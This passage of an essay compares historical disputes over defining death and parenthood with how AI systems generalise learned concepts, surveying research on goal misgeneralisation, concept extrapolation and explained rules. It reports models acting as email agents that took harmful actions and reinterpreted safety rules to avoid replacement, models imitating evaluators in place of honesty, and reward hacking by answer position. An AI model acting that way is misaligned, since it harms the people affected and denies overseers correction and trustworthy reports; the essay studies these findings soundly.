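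These were small networks in simple mazes, but large language models also learn accidental patterns. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined the Tülu 3 models, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and learned from the same example conversations. They learned, for example, to give shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian. All three models learned such patterns, though the smallest followed them most consistently.

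Developers can reduce the problem by training on cases in which the features separate. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) varied the training method and how often agents practised on levels that distinguished the true goal from a proxy. Agents that did badly on those levels were still skilful enough to pursue the proxy. This approach depends on knowing which features will separate, and in 1940 nobody would have known to include a patient with a beating heart and a dead brain.

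### Keeping two readings and asking a human

Another approach is to have the system learn several readings and ask a person when those readings conflict. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation*, from Aligned AI, where Armstrong works, tests this with photographs of faces. In the labelled photographs, every smiling face has "HAPPY" written across it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". A system trained on them might be learning to recognise expressions or to read text. It also receives unlabelled photographs, some of which combine a smile with "SAD" or an unsmiling face with "HAPPY".

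The system has to produce both classifiers. A person then labels one mixed photograph, and that label shows which classifier the developer wanted. The company's method was 92.5% accurate when only 10% of the unlabelled photographs were mixed, but mostly random answers can be 75% accurate.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, which trains two classifiers on the same labelled examples, finds the unlabelled examples on which they already disagree most, and trains them to disagree more confidently on those. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee et al.) had earlier proposed learning several hypotheses that fit the data and using a few extra labels to choose one.

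Daniels and colleagues tested their method on six sets of images or text, varying the share of new examples in which the two concepts disagreed from 10% to 100%. They had to set the minimum share the method would assume. With a minimum of 10%, it outperformed the other methods when the true share was 10%, but its accuracy fell as the share rose. With a minimum of 50%, it did best at 50% and above, and poorly below that. Engineers therefore need some idea of how often the concepts will disagree, which is hard to know in advance.

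The tests also involved two concepts that people could easily name. Armstrong told AXRP about images of one digit above another, in which people see two features, the top digit and the bottom one. A network could use any curve of either digit, and only further images show which of these features can appear without the others. He regards asking a human to choose a reading as a stopgap, and thinks a bigger challenge is to have the right one among the candidates. A judge in 1950 who tried to list every possible meaning of "mother" might have included adoptive mothers and stepmothers but would probably have missed a woman who supplied only the egg.

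Asking people can also introduce an ambiguity. If a human evaluator makes no mistakes during training, the true answer is always the one the evaluator approves. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that a system may then learn to imitate the evaluator instead of being honest. Imitation and honesty lead to different answers when the evaluator is wrong, which is when an honest answer would be most useful.

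Even an honest system needs to know whom to ask and what to ask them. If the hospital's system asked a transplant surgeon whether a brain-dead patient was dead, the surgeon would probably say yes. A single answer is enough to choose between reading text and recognising expressions, but the surgeon's answer doesn't settle whether the system should also cancel the patient's drugs while the family is in court.

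### Teaching the reasons for a rule

Developers can also tell a model what its training examples are meant to show. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested this with preferences about cheese. The examples, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, could express a liking for affordable or American things. Before training two copies of a language model on these examples, the researchers trained each copy on documents that discussed a different written set of principles. One set explained the preferences by affordability and the other by support for America.

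Both copies then learned from the same cheese examples. Afterwards, the first preferred cheaper options in fields such as art and transport, and the second favoured pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The explanation determined which successor concept each copy learned from the examples.

Li and colleagues also tested models as email agents that could take harmful actions to avoid being replaced. Some models reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify causing harm. One model did this at a rate of 20% when the principles were bare rules, 12% when the rules were more detailed, and 2% when the principles explained the values behind the original rules.

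Other evidence is mixed. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* followed the same approach with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and reports that training on conversations instilled the traits robustly, including in unfamiliar situations. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about AI systems behaving well or badly. The effects tended to disappear after the model was trained further in reasoning, and they did not carry over to more realistic tests. These documents did not explain a particular rule, so the result does not contradict the cheese experiment, but it does mean that developers can't assume the effect of an explanation will last through the rest of a model's training.

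### How language models handle contested cases

Today's language models know a lot about the disputes over death, parenthood and embryos, but their answers are not always stable or sensible. *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026) tested models on reproductive ethics. When asked which of several procedures were explicitly prohibited, several models picked two of the prohibited procedures but missed more troubling ones, including gestating a human embryo in a baboon. This was mainly a test of known rules, so it is weak evidence of how the models would decide cases the rules don't cover.

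*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) tests whether the moral principles in a model's answers are consistent. Researchers give the model different prompts about the same scenario, such as dismissing an employee under a rigid policy, and translate its answers into logic. In one scenario, the answers to two prompts together implied that a factual description was equivalent to a statement of what someone ought to do. A model with that inconsistency would be a poor guide to brain death, where people have often confused the patient's state with what doctors should do.

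The wording of a case can also hide the feature that matters. According to an ancient story, Plato defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes responded by holding up a plucked chicken. *Value generalisation 2* describes an informal test in which its author told the model Claude 5 Fable that Diogenes was holding a small, pale fellow by the neck and arguing that he was too stupid to be human. The model recognized the resemblance to the old story but maintained that the fellow was human, and did not mention that he might be a chicken. One reader objected that onlookers could see the bird, while the model had only a few words. That is a fair objection to a single prompt, but a model advising a hospital would often depend on someone else's description too, and "a patient with a beating heart" and "a body on a ventilator" can describe the same person.

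A better test would ask a model about the same brain-dead patient while varying the wording, the purpose of the question and the surgeon's motives. When John's surgeon acted out of spite, people gave different answers about whether John was dead. A model trained on human writing might do the same, and it would be useful to find out before a hospital relied on the model.

### What may carry over from the human cases

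The human cases suggest several rules for a system like the hospital's. These rules are inferences from history, and the experiments only partly support them.

The system should keep both readings of "dead" for as long as it can, and take no irreversible step when they conflict. *Reward splintering for AI design* similarly proposes a conservative mix when a value can be extended in more than one way. This works well when both readings permit the same action, such as leaving the ventilator on for an hour while a neurologist examines the patient. But organs deteriorate during the wait, and another patient may need the bed. Armstrong accepts that mixing does not really work when two values are directly opposed. Leaning towards life, as Hans Jonas advised, also means choosing one reading over the other.

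For each action, the system's designers should find out what the old rule protected. Stopping drugs when a patient dies avoids pointless treatment, while waiting for death before taking organs prevents surgeons from harming living patients. The designers can then give the system a separate condition for each action, as Roger Dworkin wanted the law to do. The email experiment gives this idea some support, since models that had learned the reasons for their rules misused the rules less. But an explanation can be wrong, and a model trained on the British government's case for concealing mitochondrial donors' names would have learned the government's mistake.

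The system should also separate questions that evidence can answer from questions that somebody has to decide. A scan may show whether blood is reaching a donor's brain, but not whether the loss of that blood flow should count as death. The system should take the first question to a doctor and the second to whoever has the authority to set the hospital's policy. If it treats the second question as missing data, it may keep collecting evidence that cannot help, or become confident without good reason.

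Some of an AI system's readings of a concept will be convenient, because they raise its score or benefit the company that owns it. Convenience is a reason to examine a reading closely, as it was with the Harvard committee's criterion, but it doesn't prove the reading wrong. Engineers can reverse the incentive to check whether it affects the reading. If the system calls a patient dead when it is rewarded for freeing beds, but calls an identical patient alive when it is rewarded for keeping patients in treatment, its reading depends on the reward.

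Finally, someone must be able to appeal, as Jahi McMath's mother could in court. A hospital's AI system could record which interpretation it used, tell the family, and let someone outside the company overrule it. *Reward splintering for AI design* proposes that an AI system check with people at first but continue on its own when they can no longer guide it. An appeal would then be of little use, because nobody could judge whether the system had been right.

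### Where the comparison is weak

**Institutions give public reasons for their decisions, but a change inside a network may go unnoticed.** Justice Kennard could attack the majority's argument in the Calverts' case because it was in print. Brown and Young had to test their agents to discover that they preferred shapes. Asking a model for its reasons doesn't fully solve this problem. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained models on pro-American rules and asked them to explain their choices. Some answers cited a rule and others cited benefits to America, depending on how the researchers had justified the rules. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), models trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A learned to choose by position, and their reasoning became disconnected from the answers they selected.

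Engineers have some ways to examine the concepts a network has learned. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) presents one, Concept Splitting, which searches for narrower concepts within a learned concept. It then finds examples that strongly activate each narrower concept, so that people can work out what that concept represents. This could reveal that a network's concept of death had two parts, but not which part should matter.

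Institutions have not always been open either. The Harvard committee's dean softened its sentence about organs before publication. Clinton argues that the drafters of the Uniform Determination of Death Act gave up conceptual clarity to make it broadly acceptable, so readers cannot find a single line of reasoning in its text. In Europe, a transplant society's conference has recently proposed a unified definition of death. *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death* counts a person as dead after five minutes without circulation if nothing will restore blood flow to the brain, and allows any later procedure that does not restore it. That definition would suit surgeons who restart blood flow elsewhere in the donor's body. But the conference stated its conditions, so a critic can object to a particular one, which few people outside a company could do with a change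 in its model.

**Institutions usually had years to debate a new definition, but an AI system may apply one within moments.** Thirteen years passed between the Harvard report and the presidential commission's, during which doctors and lawyers could criticise the new criterion for death. A hospital's AI system might apply its interpretation to thousands of patients before anyone noticed a problem. Institutions sometimes act quickly too, as when Alabama's legislature protected IVF clinics less than three weeks after the court's ruling. Developers can also require a system to wait before certain actions, but the delay helps only if the system, or someone monitoring it, recognises that the case is unusual.

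**Different jurisdictions can try different answers, but one company may deploy the same model everywhere.** Jahi McMath's mother could take her to New Jersey because its law differed from California's. Variation between places also lets people compare results, as lawyers do with the British and Californian rules on surrogacy. If thousands of hospitals used one model, a family could find the same interpretation of "dead" in all of them. Using several models would help only if they differed in what they had learned. The three Tülu models differed greatly in size but had learned the same accidental patterns from the same data. Hospitals could add local instructions, but these would have to anticipate the cases in which the model's interpretation was wrong.

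**People affected by a court's decision often have a say in the case.** The Calverts and Anna Johnson did, but someone affected by how a model interprets a concept may not even know that another interpretation was possible. Developers can invite comments on a model's principles, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* mentions public feedback on the document that describes how its models should behave. Such feedback comes from people who already know that a problem exists. The contrast with human decisions is weaker than it seems, though, because the unconscious patients and newborns in these disputes could not speak for themselves either.

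**A legislature can amend a text, but a company has to retrain a network, which may keep some of what it learned earlier.** Nevada amended its brain death law in 2017. Brown and Young's agents kept values from their first stage, and the models that had learned to choose option A recovered only unevenly when researchers gave them unbiased questions.

AI developers also publish principles that they can revise. OpenAI calls its Model Spec an evolving document and has a process for changing it, but changing the text does not by itself change the model. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* describes how a model might learn most of its written values, but with unprincipled exceptions that earn it more reward. Amending a statute does not change everyone's concepts either, as the Ohio survey showed, but a judge can apply the new statute to the next case whatever the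 public believes. A model may still follow its old pattern even after retraining.

Language models also have an advantage over the agents in mazes because they are trained on writing about past disputes. *Value generalisation 2* grants that they are good at discussing how different value systems would treat a case. Their training text covers both criteria for death many times and probably includes the arguments of Jonas and Kennard, so a model asked about brain death can describe what the losing side wanted to protect. That makes the human record more useful to a language model than to a system trained only on hospital data. The record helps least with a split that nobody has written about, where the model would have to detect that a familiar word had acquired two meanings before it could check with anyone which one to use.
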